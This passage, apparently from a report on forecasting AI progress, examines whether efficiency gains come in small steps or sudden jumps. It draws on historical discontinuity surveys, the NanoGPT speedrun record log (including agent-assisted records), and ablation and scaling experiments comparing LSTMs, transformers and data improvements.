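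The contest result is weak evidence for continuity. The contest had run only twice before, so the earlier trend rests on two data points. At the rate of improvement between those two contests, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead of the trend on the raw error rate.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against each other on standard computers. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump, equal to four years of progress, came in 2008, when the association introduced a strong new program and faster computers at about the same time, and both seem to have contributed.

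Go was not among the surveyed trends, but a separate study, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had reached by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017. Progress can be slow over the whole range and still jump near the end. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was a few years to a decade ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the estimate. AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than its rivals, so spending explains part of its lead.

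### Sempere's survey and jumps from sudden investment

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. The technologies range from nuclear weapons to condoms and roller coasters. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities (24% of the 50 technologies) as big, including those in aviation, printing, aluminium and transistors.

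Sempere assumed that a closer look would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. He calculated that the first big jump came, on average, 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. From this he estimated that the yearly chance of such a jump is about 1% for technologies that have one at some point, and 0.1% for technologies in general. For AI, he raised the overall chance of a large, robust jump to 30%, and the yearly chance to perhaps 2% if one is coming. He admitted that he had no principled method for this adjustment.

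An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had investigated eight of the 50 technologies and found jumps in three, all of them large and robust. This roughly supports Sempere's assumption of one third, though eight is a very small sample. The researcher also worried that some entries were too broad. Robotics, for example, contains many technologies, so at least one may well have jumped even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked his data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones.

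His individual judgments are debatable too. He counted transistors because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits practical. The MOSFET became enormously important, but when engineers invented it in 1959, it was slower and less reliable than the existing type, and the cost of computing kept falling at practically the same rate.

Sempere's essay called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a possible discontinuity. It had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest model of a few months before. One commenter objected that OpenAI had simply spent more to follow a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's loss falls as the model and its training grow. If there was a jump, it was in spending, which forecasters can examine separately.

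The commenter then estimated how large such a jump could be. A secret five-year American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, or ten thousand times as much as the leading AI projects of the time. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing fast enough to increase by that factor in slightly less than four years. Leading projects have since become far more expensive, so it is harder for anyone to outspend them by as much.

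Another commenter pointed out that several of the jumps AI Impacts found had come from sudden investment. They added that a model could be exactly on trend at predicting text and still jump in another important ability, such as reasoning or writing code, though they doubted GPT-3 had done so.

Whether to count these jumps depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know how suddenly a dangerous system might appear should count them, because the danger is the same whoever paid for the system. But these jumps are poor evidence about whether engineering gains add up smoothly. The *Great Eastern* was so large because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea, so its size doesn't show that small improvements in shipbuilding suddenly combined.

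### From ships and bombs to software

At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, a ten-year jump in AI would be a single step of about a millionfold. Hardly anyone expects that from one piece of engineering, so its absence so far is not surprising. A two-year jump, or sixteenfold, could still disrupt the plans of companies and governments, but AI Impacts did not set out to count jumps that small. Grace lists the full distribution of step sizes as an open question, although the averaging argument depends on it.

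The survey also gives only mixed support to the idea that technologies with many parts progress more smoothly. Grace finds the idea intuitive but notes that the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially jumpy, though the idea implies they should have been among the jumpiest. In support of the idea, the capacity of communication lines multiplied by their length grew smoothly from 1840 to 2015, through several generations of technology. But ships and tall buildings also have many parts, and trends in the size of objects averaged more than five jumps each.

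The difference may be that one person can decide how big to make a ship. The size of a training run is similar, because a company with enough money can choose it. Making training ten times more efficient, however, takes many separate improvements, so the record of communication lines is probably the better guide to efficiency.

People disagree about how much weight any of this deserves for advanced AI. In a discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that the history of boats and buildings is almost irrelevant to a new kind of technology. He says that someone who has walked into a bookshop should not worry that most shops don't sell books. He thinks the relevant precedent is human intelligence, which has already transformed the world once.

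The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that if abrupt, high-impact advances are rare across many fields, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows it. He would start from about a 5% chance of such an advance in AI and revise it if AI involved something comparable to the new physics behind nuclear weapons, but he saw nothing like that. Shah's approach suits faster kernels and better parallelism schemes, which extend systems that engineers already understand. It is less reliable for an AI system built on a new principle, because the past rate of improvement may come from a different technology.

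## Step-by-step records of one training task

The NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest mentioned earlier, offers direct evidence about AI engineering on one small task, whereas old ships and bridges offer only indirect evidence. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts unseen web text to a set accuracy, and the fastest time wins. Almost every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what each improvement changed and how many seconds it saved.

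The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, mostly in small steps. In October 2026 it fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 seconds in a single step.

### The rules

The contest's organizer, Jordan (2024), gives the target in *Modded-NanoGPT* as a loss of 3.28 on a public collection of web text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Since e^−3.28 is about 0.038, a model at the target typically gives the right token a probability of about 4%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reached this loss in 45 minutes with a replication of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and his run became the first record.

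The rules fix the chips, the text and the target, but let contestants change almost everything else. Contestants started from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and have since dropped some layers and added large tables of extra parameters. Each entrant must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target at a significance level of 1%, so that a lucky run doesn't count as a record. The recorded time excludes the minutes spent compiling the code beforehand. After the 21st record, Jordan banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but added some 25 minutes of untimed compilation.

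Because the hardware is fixed, nobody can set a record by outspending the others, as the builders of the *Great Eastern* did. Contestants publish only what worked, though, so the log records the size of each gain but not the number of failed attempts behind it. METR (2026) points out this limitation in its analysis of the contest.

### The first 77 records

METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, for a total speedup of 31x. The first record was the baseline, which leaves 76 improvements, and the average improvement was

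31^(1/76) ≈ 1.046, or about 4.6%.

METR also rated how original each change was. It called a change shallow if the contributor only tuned a setting or adopted a library, and moderate if adapting a known technique took real expertise. Shallow and moderate changes together produced about 21x of the 31x. On a log scale, that is about 89% of the total (ln 21 ÷ ln 31), which leaves about 1.5x for deeper ideas.

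This supports the continuity argument less strongly than it appears to, because the improvements shrank steeply. The first eleven averaged 22% each and the next 65 averaged 2%. The three largest, all in 2024, each made training between 1.4 and 1.5 times faster. Because such large steps count heavily in the variance, the 76 improvements averaged out luck only about as well as 18 equal ones would have.

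The early steps were large partly because contestants were catching up with known methods. METR found that only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Over the whole period, techniques taken directly from papers or libraries contributed a 6.7x speedup, which is more than half of the total gain on a log scale. Adaptations of existing work contributed 3.0x and inventions 1.6x. A contestant who had started with the best published methods of 2024 would have begun well below 45 minutes and seen a much flatter curve.

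### Muon, FlexAttention and an ignored setting

The only invention among the first 20 records was Muon, an optimizer, which is a rule that turns the measured slope of the loss into a change to each parameter. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, and the raw update to a matrix is often much stronger in a few directions than in the rest. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. The update G can be factored into U S Vᵀ, where S holds the strengths, and Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ.

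Computing this factorization exactly at every step would have made the optimizer too slow to be useful, according to Jordan. Muon instead scales G down and puts it through five rounds of matrix multiplication, which chips do quickly. Each round turns a strength s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

After five rounds, a direction that started at strength 1 and one that started at 0.01 both end up at about 0.70. Directions that started at other strengths can end up as high as 1.13, but Jordan found that this unevenness hardly matters.

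Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024, a speedup of 1.26x. Its full benefit was larger, since Jordan estimates that it lets a model learn the same amount from about a third less text. Contestants achieved more of this benefit over many later records by tuning Muon, dividing its extra arithmetic among the eight chips and finding better coefficients for its formula. METR rates Muon a breakthrough because other developers adopted it, including for the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the 1.5x that METR attributes to deeper ideas is too small to include most of the follow-up work, which depended on Muon. Rating each record separately therefore makes deep ideas look less important than they were.

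Record 12, in November 2024, depended on work done outside the contest. In attention, a model compares each token with earlier ones to find what is relevant to the next prediction. Contestants had been training on sequences of 1,024 tokens and comparing each token with all the earlier ones. FlexAttention, a newly released part of the PyTorch software library, lets programmers choose which comparisons to make and still get fast code. A contestant used it to move to sequences of about 64,000 tokens, and the record fell by 30%, from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. METR counts this as a fairly shallow contribution because the contestant essentially just switched to FlexAttention, although FlexAttention itself is sophisticated. A month earlier, installing a newer version of PyTorch had cut the time by 8%.

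Station, an AI research agent built by Dualverse AI, discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called window_size, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. Station's record, which raised the minimum learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) and started training on shorter sequences, saved only 1.3%. But if a short program that dozens of people were competing to speed up could contain such a bug for months, the much larger programs inside AI companies probably contain many like it.

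Systems engineering can also matter without raising the amount of text processed per second. Karpathy's run needed 10 billion tokens, almost 14 times as many as the 0.73 billion needed by the three-minute record of early 2025. The record run processed only about a tenth more text per second, however. Contestants had made the model do more work on each token, and faster code offset much of the time this added, so processing speed alone leaves out most of what the engineers achieved.

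A model of 124 million parameters is tiny compared with frontier models (Reflection's Beam has 501 billion), so some of these gains may disappear at larger sizes. Jordan tested this by scaling up the October 2024 code to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, while Karpathy's replication cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the time, the small model was training 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. On a log scale, about 70% of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size, although the two comparisons use different measures of success. Jordan expects some tricks not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

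### Smooth by record number, uneven by date

A forum user ran a statistical test for breaks in the trend. The test tries every possible breakpoint and picks the one where letting the slope change improves the fit most. The strongest break was at record 12, the switch to FlexAttention. On a log-log plot, the slope went from −0.80 before the break to −0.53 after it, so doubling the number of records cut the time by about 43% in the first phase and 31% in the second.

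Record 12 was itself a large gain, but progress per record slowed after it. Contestants had used up many of the known techniques, and the times then closely followed a new, shallower trend line. This fits the averaging argument well, but only when the times are plotted against record number.

Progress was much more uneven over calendar time. No one improved the record between early June and early October 2024. Contestants then set ten records in less than seven weeks, cutting the time from 31.4 to 5.03 minutes. Those ten records account for 53% of the log gain over the 22 months that METR studied. Progress nearly stopped again in early 2025, when the record fell by only about 4% between February and a new PyTorch version in July. It then sped up, as the title of the forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* indicates. Changes to the model and its training saved about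 19 seconds and systems engineering saved 9 seconds, according to the post's rough estimates.

The bursts depended on volunteers' attention and on what other people had recently released. A company with a steady staff would probably see fewer long pauses. But contestants have a reason to publish each small gain immediately, because they get public credit for every record. A company may instead release a year's improvements together.

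For forecasting, the dates of the records matter more than their place in the sequence. A forecaster who knew that the next ten records would each save 2% would still need to know whether they would take seven weeks or seven months.

### The fall to 6.7 seconds

By autumn 2026 the record was 67.56 seconds, and recent improvements had mostly cut the time by 0.4% to 4%, with one cut of 8%. A single entry then cut it by 41%, to 39.9 seconds. That entry combined at least six changes, including less precise arithmetic, a shallower network and an 84.6-million-row table of short token sequences. On October 28, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds, a further cut of 83%.

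Herman Brunborg noticed that the ordinary processors (CPUs) beside the eight chips were mostly idle. He used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. After "If you prick us, do we not", for example, the table can supply "bleed". On a few famous or unusual passages that appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, the hints cut the loss from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2. Most of the total gain came from ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

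| Record | Speedup | Log share, 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.26x | 4% |
| Four changes to the network's design | 1.47x | 6% |
| New PyTorch version | 1.09x | 1.5% |
| FlexAttention | 1.43x | 6% |
| Station's two changes | 1.01x | 0.2% |
| Bundle of at least six changes | 1.69x | 9% |
| Lookup table of hints | 5.95x | 30% |

The lookup table accounts for almost a third of the log gain since May 2024 and slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined. On the slope fitted after record 12, a tenfold cut would have taken about 77 times as many records as contestants had set so far, or roughly seven thousand, but they achieved it in two. Although the number of records has grown since March, together they now average out luck only about as well as nine equal steps would, down from 18 then.

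The 5.95x speedup equals about one year of progress at the average pace since the contest began, or nearly three years at the slower pace between February 2025 and March 2026. Both figures are far below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used, but a ten-year jump at the slower pace would have required cutting the training time to less than a tenth of a second.

The contest therefore produced many small gains and then a large one, as expected from the heavy-tailed distributions described earlier. The large gain was hard to foresee from two years of data, partly because the log recorded what contestants had improved but not which resources they had left unused. The idle processors and unread text were an overhang, a stock of resources that were available but not yet applied.

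The same method would probably cut the cost of frontier training by less than a factor of six. The small model trains on only a small part of the text behind the lookup table, so the hints give it access to much that it has never seen, whereas a frontier model has already trained on trillions of tokens. The contest also rewards predicting text by any means, including looking up the end of a quotation, which does not make a model better at reasoning. Brunborg's result is stronger evidence that one narrow measure can jump than that AI ability as a whole can.

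### From GPT-2 to nanochat

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. By January 2026, Karpathy's training program, nanochat, could train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a collection of 22 tests for about $73, in three hours on eight H100s. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun.

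In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold improvement might divide into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizing how the code runs and 8x from better data. He offers the split as a quick plausibility check and did not measure the parts. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users linked to, while nanochat was trained on a carefully filtered set of educational pages, which should help a lot on tests of knowledge and reasoning. On Byrnes's numbers, the code optimizations account for only 14% of the improvement on a log scale, and they raised efficiency by about 14% a year.

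Other estimates give systems engineering a much larger role. METR cites two analyses of efficiency gains since 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707x on fixed hardware, and Hans Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75x. Both estimate that the number of FLOPs needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27x to 41x over seven years. Processing those FLOPs faster therefore accounts for a factor of roughly 17 to 26 in Whitfill's total, but only 2 or 3 in Gundlach's.

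The gap probably comes largely from what each comparison holds fixed. Whitfill's total includes the gains from 16-bit arithmetic and from FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention. Code from 2019 would run inefficiently on a modern chip, so a comparison on fixed hardware counts all the gain from adapting it as engineering. A comparison of actual training costs in each year credits much of that gain to the chip. The contribution of systems engineering, which the continuity argument relies on, is therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten, even for one of the field's most closely studied models.

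### What AI agents have added

The contest's official history credits four of the records up to March 2026 jointly to AI agents and people. According to the times in Brunborg's list, each cut training time by between 0.5% and 1.3%, and together they made training about 4% faster. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, but notes that recent human records were similar. It also does not know how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed. A fifth result came from the company Recursive, whose *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* lists the speedrun among three benchmarks. Recursive's automated system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*.

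More systematic tests have used another track of the contest, which is scored by the number of training steps. Contestants may change little except the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did about 10,000 runs. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents drew heavily on ideas that people were publishing at the time, and the company's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents did not improve on the baseline.

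In a later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and started 18 models from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record at the time was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps in under nine days and closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method, and most found similar ideas. The stronger ones got further by retesting borderline results and noticing when an old improvement had stopped helping.

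The runs also show how much improvements depend on one another. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new mechanism made them useless. Claude Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. A contestant who tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help would never find such pairs, while an agent that can do thousands of runs can search for them systematically.

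## Controlled experiments on where efficiency gains came from

The speedrun began in 2024 with a transformer, so its log leaves out all earlier improvements. The best-known estimate for the longer period, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The paper's rough extrapolation is that better methods from 2014 to 2023 helped as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

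Later experiments suggest that two changes produced most of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain, and that the gain kept growing because companies kept training larger models. A gain of this size, equal to more than 14 halvings of the compute needed, could otherwise be mistaken for the result of many inventions.

### How the smooth trend was estimated

Ho and colleagues gathered usable results for about 231 models on three standard collections of text. For the main analysis they kept at most three models from each paper, which left about 180, and fitted one formula to these. In simplified form, the formula is

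L = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt),

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the year. The fit determines the other values. Progress enters only through the two exponential terms, so it is smooth by assumption. The study measures an average rate and is weak evidence that improvements really arrived steadily.

The researchers compared the rates of progress before and after several cut-off years to see whether the pace had changed. The difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer. For the other years, progress was usually only slightly faster after the cut-off, so the researchers saw no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, although a smaller one could have gone undetected in their data. In a separate fit, they estimated the transformer's own gain at 7.2x (95% interval of 3.3x to 46x),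 or about a fifth of the total on a log scale.

The total efficiency gain is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues point out that no two models in the data differ in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, and halving every 22 months would produce only about a 30-fold gain in nine years.

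Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) identifies another problem with the estimate, which divides the improvement per year by the improvement from more data. If the models trained on the most text tended to use worse methods than others of their time, extra text would look less useful than it is, and yearly progress would look faster. Whitfill compared the fitted benefit of extra text with experiments that held the method fixed and concluded, as a first pass, that the rate might be nine times too high. The gain over the whole period would then be about threefold. Anson Ho, the original estimate's first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his later essay for Epoch AI.

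Newer studies of released models don't settle whether efficiency gains depend on compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports gains of 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also estimates progress from released models, had too few models at different scales to test for this dependence. Testing for it requires training old and new designs side by side.

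### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested where efficiency gains came from, and revised their results in November 2026. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and retuned the learning rate. They then compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. A model at that loss typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5%, so these models are very weak.

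| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each main operation instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17x |
| A simpler normalization formula | 1.09x |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | less than 1.05x |

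None of these changes alone produced a 2x efficiency gain, and their gains overlapped heavily. When the researchers reversed four post-2017 changes together, the model needed 1.33x as much compute, compared with the 3.55x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. From the older LSTM design to the modern transformer, they measured a total gain of 7.9x, compared with a predicted 21.7x.

The switch from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes about sixfold in both calculations (21.7 ÷ 3.55 and 7.9 ÷ 1.33), so nearly all the shortfall comes from the small changes. The paper compares the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. A list of published 20% and 40% gains can exaggerate the contribution of small steps in the same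 way.

The split is less certain than these figures suggest. They come from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7x for the four small changes and 5.9x for the whole path, which would leave only about 2.2x for the switch to the transformer.

Neither method comes close to explaining a gain in the thousands. Even after adding estimates from other studies for better datasets (3x), better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6x) and mixture of experts (2x), the researchers reached only 75.8x for small models, about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold estimate.

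### Training old and new designs at several sizes

The missing gains appear when the models grow. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes and found that loss fell along these curves:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

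LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is training compute in FLOPs, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in C.

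Over the tested range, the advantage grew from 7.9x to 29x. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives about 77x. The small changes had little effect on the slope, since a transformer built to the 2017 recipe had an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093.

The other scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into model size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla found that size and text should grow at similar rates. Their formula recommends a model 2.8 times larger and 3.5 times as much text for the same increase in compute.

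Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction without training any models. They assumed DeepMind's formula for the loss was right, inserted OpenAI's recommended sizes, and calculated how much compute a better-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss. The gain is about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs (their figure for 2023) and about 18x at 10²⁴ FLOPs.

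| Source of the gain by 2023 | Compute-equivalent gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Improvements treated as independent of scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The total is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold estimate. The researchers suggest that better data, many small improvements they did not test, or errors in their exponents could explain the rest. If small improvements explained all of it, the two large ones would still account for 72% of the gain on a log scale.

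### One old invention can look like many new ones

The measured exponent helps illustrate Byrnes's point that one scale-dependent invention can look like steady progress. If a new method starts out ten times as efficient as the old one, its advantage grows as C^0.39, and companies use four times as much compute each year, then that advantage grows by about 70% a year without any further invention.

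At the start: compute C, advantage 10x.

Five years later: compute 1,024 × C, advantage 10 × 1,024^0.39 ≈ 149x.

Efficiency rises by 72% a year when measured against the old method, although nobody has invented anything since the start. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over transformers without mixture of experts stays at 2x under the researchers' assumptions.

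It is then hard to divide credit between inventors and the companies that buy chips. Studies usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues showed this is wrong, and offers an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, so better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them.

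If scale explains most of the smooth trend, the trend is weak evidence that many small gains produced it. The transformer's arrival also looks more abrupt. At the 2.8x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 77x step equals about four years of progress. But if the transformer produced much of that trend, progress without it was slower. At Byrnes's rough figure of 30% a year for other changes to the learning algorithm, 77x would equal almost 17 years, well over AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The 7.2x step from Ho and colleagues' separate fit would equal between seven and eight years at the same rate.

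A scale-dependent improvement need not cause a jump if researchers find it early. The mistake about model size wasted little compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs and would have wasted a great deal at 10²⁴. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that researchers corrected it soon after it began to matter. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that a large saving is easier to notice. Growing compute therefore helps researchers find such improvements. However, a method that looks useless in small experiments could remain undiscovered until someone tries it at a scale where its advantage is already large, which would cause an abrupt jump.

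### Why the speedrun points the other way

In the speedrun, by contrast, changes that METR rated as shallow or moderate supplied 89% of the log gain up to March 2026. This is compatible with an 88% share for two innovations in the longer history, because the speedrun's baseline already included both. Its first program was a transformer, and its developers knew DeepMind's results on model size.

The contest also fixes the target loss, so training runs shrink as contestants find ways to reach it with less compute. Such a contest is unlikely to reveal a gain that appears only in larger models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew because training runs got larger.

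The percentages also measure different things. METR classified changes by how original they were, so a shallow change could still produce a large gain, such as the 1.43x from FlexAttention. Gundlach and colleagues grouped changes by whether the gain grew with compute.

Hans Gundlach compared the speedrun with his team's experiments in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The speedrun fits a gain of about 1.61x a year from 2019 to 2026. For models trained with around 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the experiments imply 1.58x a year from 2012 to 2023. The match is partly a coincidence, since the experimental figure includes the switch to the transformer and the speedrun figure does not. From 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77x.

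Gundlach thinks that some speedrun tricks fail in larger models and that his team probably missed some innovations. If small improvements did contribute the extra 2.4x, the two large innovations' share of the total gain, measured in logs, would fall from 88% to about 80%. The two records are consistent if rare inventions account for most of the long-run gain and small changes account for most of the progress between those inventions.

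### How well the extrapolation holds up

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The 352x figure applies to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, about five orders of magnitude more compute. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, largely accepts that scale matters but objects that the study involves "heroically extrapolating" across this gap. How an advantage grows with scale could change at larger scales.

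Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain at that distance. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Without fixing any measured point, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. The two large innovations' share of the log gain varies much less, staying between about 85% and 91% in the narrower range if the small changes still contribute 2.6x. An earlier version by Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930x, about twice the current estimate, and the share at close to 90%, nearly the same as now.

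A poor choice of LSTM would affect both figures. The researchers used a single-layer network and found that two layers did worse at every size. They also left out dropout, which earlier LSTM recipes had used, because a test model reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. But almost nobody has studied how to train large LSTMs well, while thousands of people have spent years tuning transformers. A better recipe might steepen the LSTM's curve and shrink the transformer's advantage.

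The short training passages may have biased the result in the opposite direction, by understating the transformer's advantage. The researchers trained on sequences of 128 tokens, about a paragraph, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may gain more from longer texts.

Mixture of experts is another reason to think that the study understates the importance of scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, and instead assumed a fixed gain of 2x. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and found that its advantage over ordinary models grows as a power of compute. They predicted a gain of over 7x at 10²² FLOPs for a design that uses about 3% of its experts on each token. To test this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token. It matched the performance of an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter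 model trained on the same trillion tokens, and used about a seventh of the compute.

If this 7x replaced the assumed 2x and counted as scale-dependent, the log share of scale-dependent improvements would rise to about 97% and be spread over three innovations. However, the design dates from 2025, and developers in 2023 used less efficient versions. Other estimates at 10²⁰ FLOPs differ widely. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds a 40% saving, a gain of about 1.7x, while Forethought cites a study that found 20x. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), adding experts sometimes mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and not the exponent. The advantage would then stay roughly the same at every scale.

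The experiments are good evidence that a few scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the efficiency gains between LSTMs and the language models of 2023. They do not establish the size of the total gain. They also cover innovations only up to 2023, so they leave out most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets either, and better data may have mattered more than better models since 2019. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

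At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a 12.0x gain, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7x. If the two gains multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total on a log scale. The two gains seem mostly independent, since a formula that adds the effects of recipe and dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores.

The 2019 baseline, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The experiment's 3.7x gain from all model changes over six years is about 24% a year, which fits their finding that most other model changes were modest.

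The 12x figure may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han point out that a small model can absorb little, so wasting its capacity on poor text hurts its performance. Large models have more capacity, and careful filtering may leave too little text to train them without repeating the same pages many times. The choice of test also matters, because a model could improve on multiple-choice questions without predicting ordinary text any better.

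Gundlach gives a lower estimate for data quality in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, so some of the later gain came from having more text and repeating it less. He suspects that better text, with the amount held fixed, improved efficiency by about 2x to 4x.

None of this shows whether the data gains came in many small steps. Each yearly dataset combines wider searches of the web with better text extraction and filtering, and Patel and Han measured only the combined effect. Developers can usually test a new filter by training a small model on its output, so many separate gains seem plausible, but nobody has published a step-by-step record of data improvements like the one for the speedrun.

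### Differences between developers

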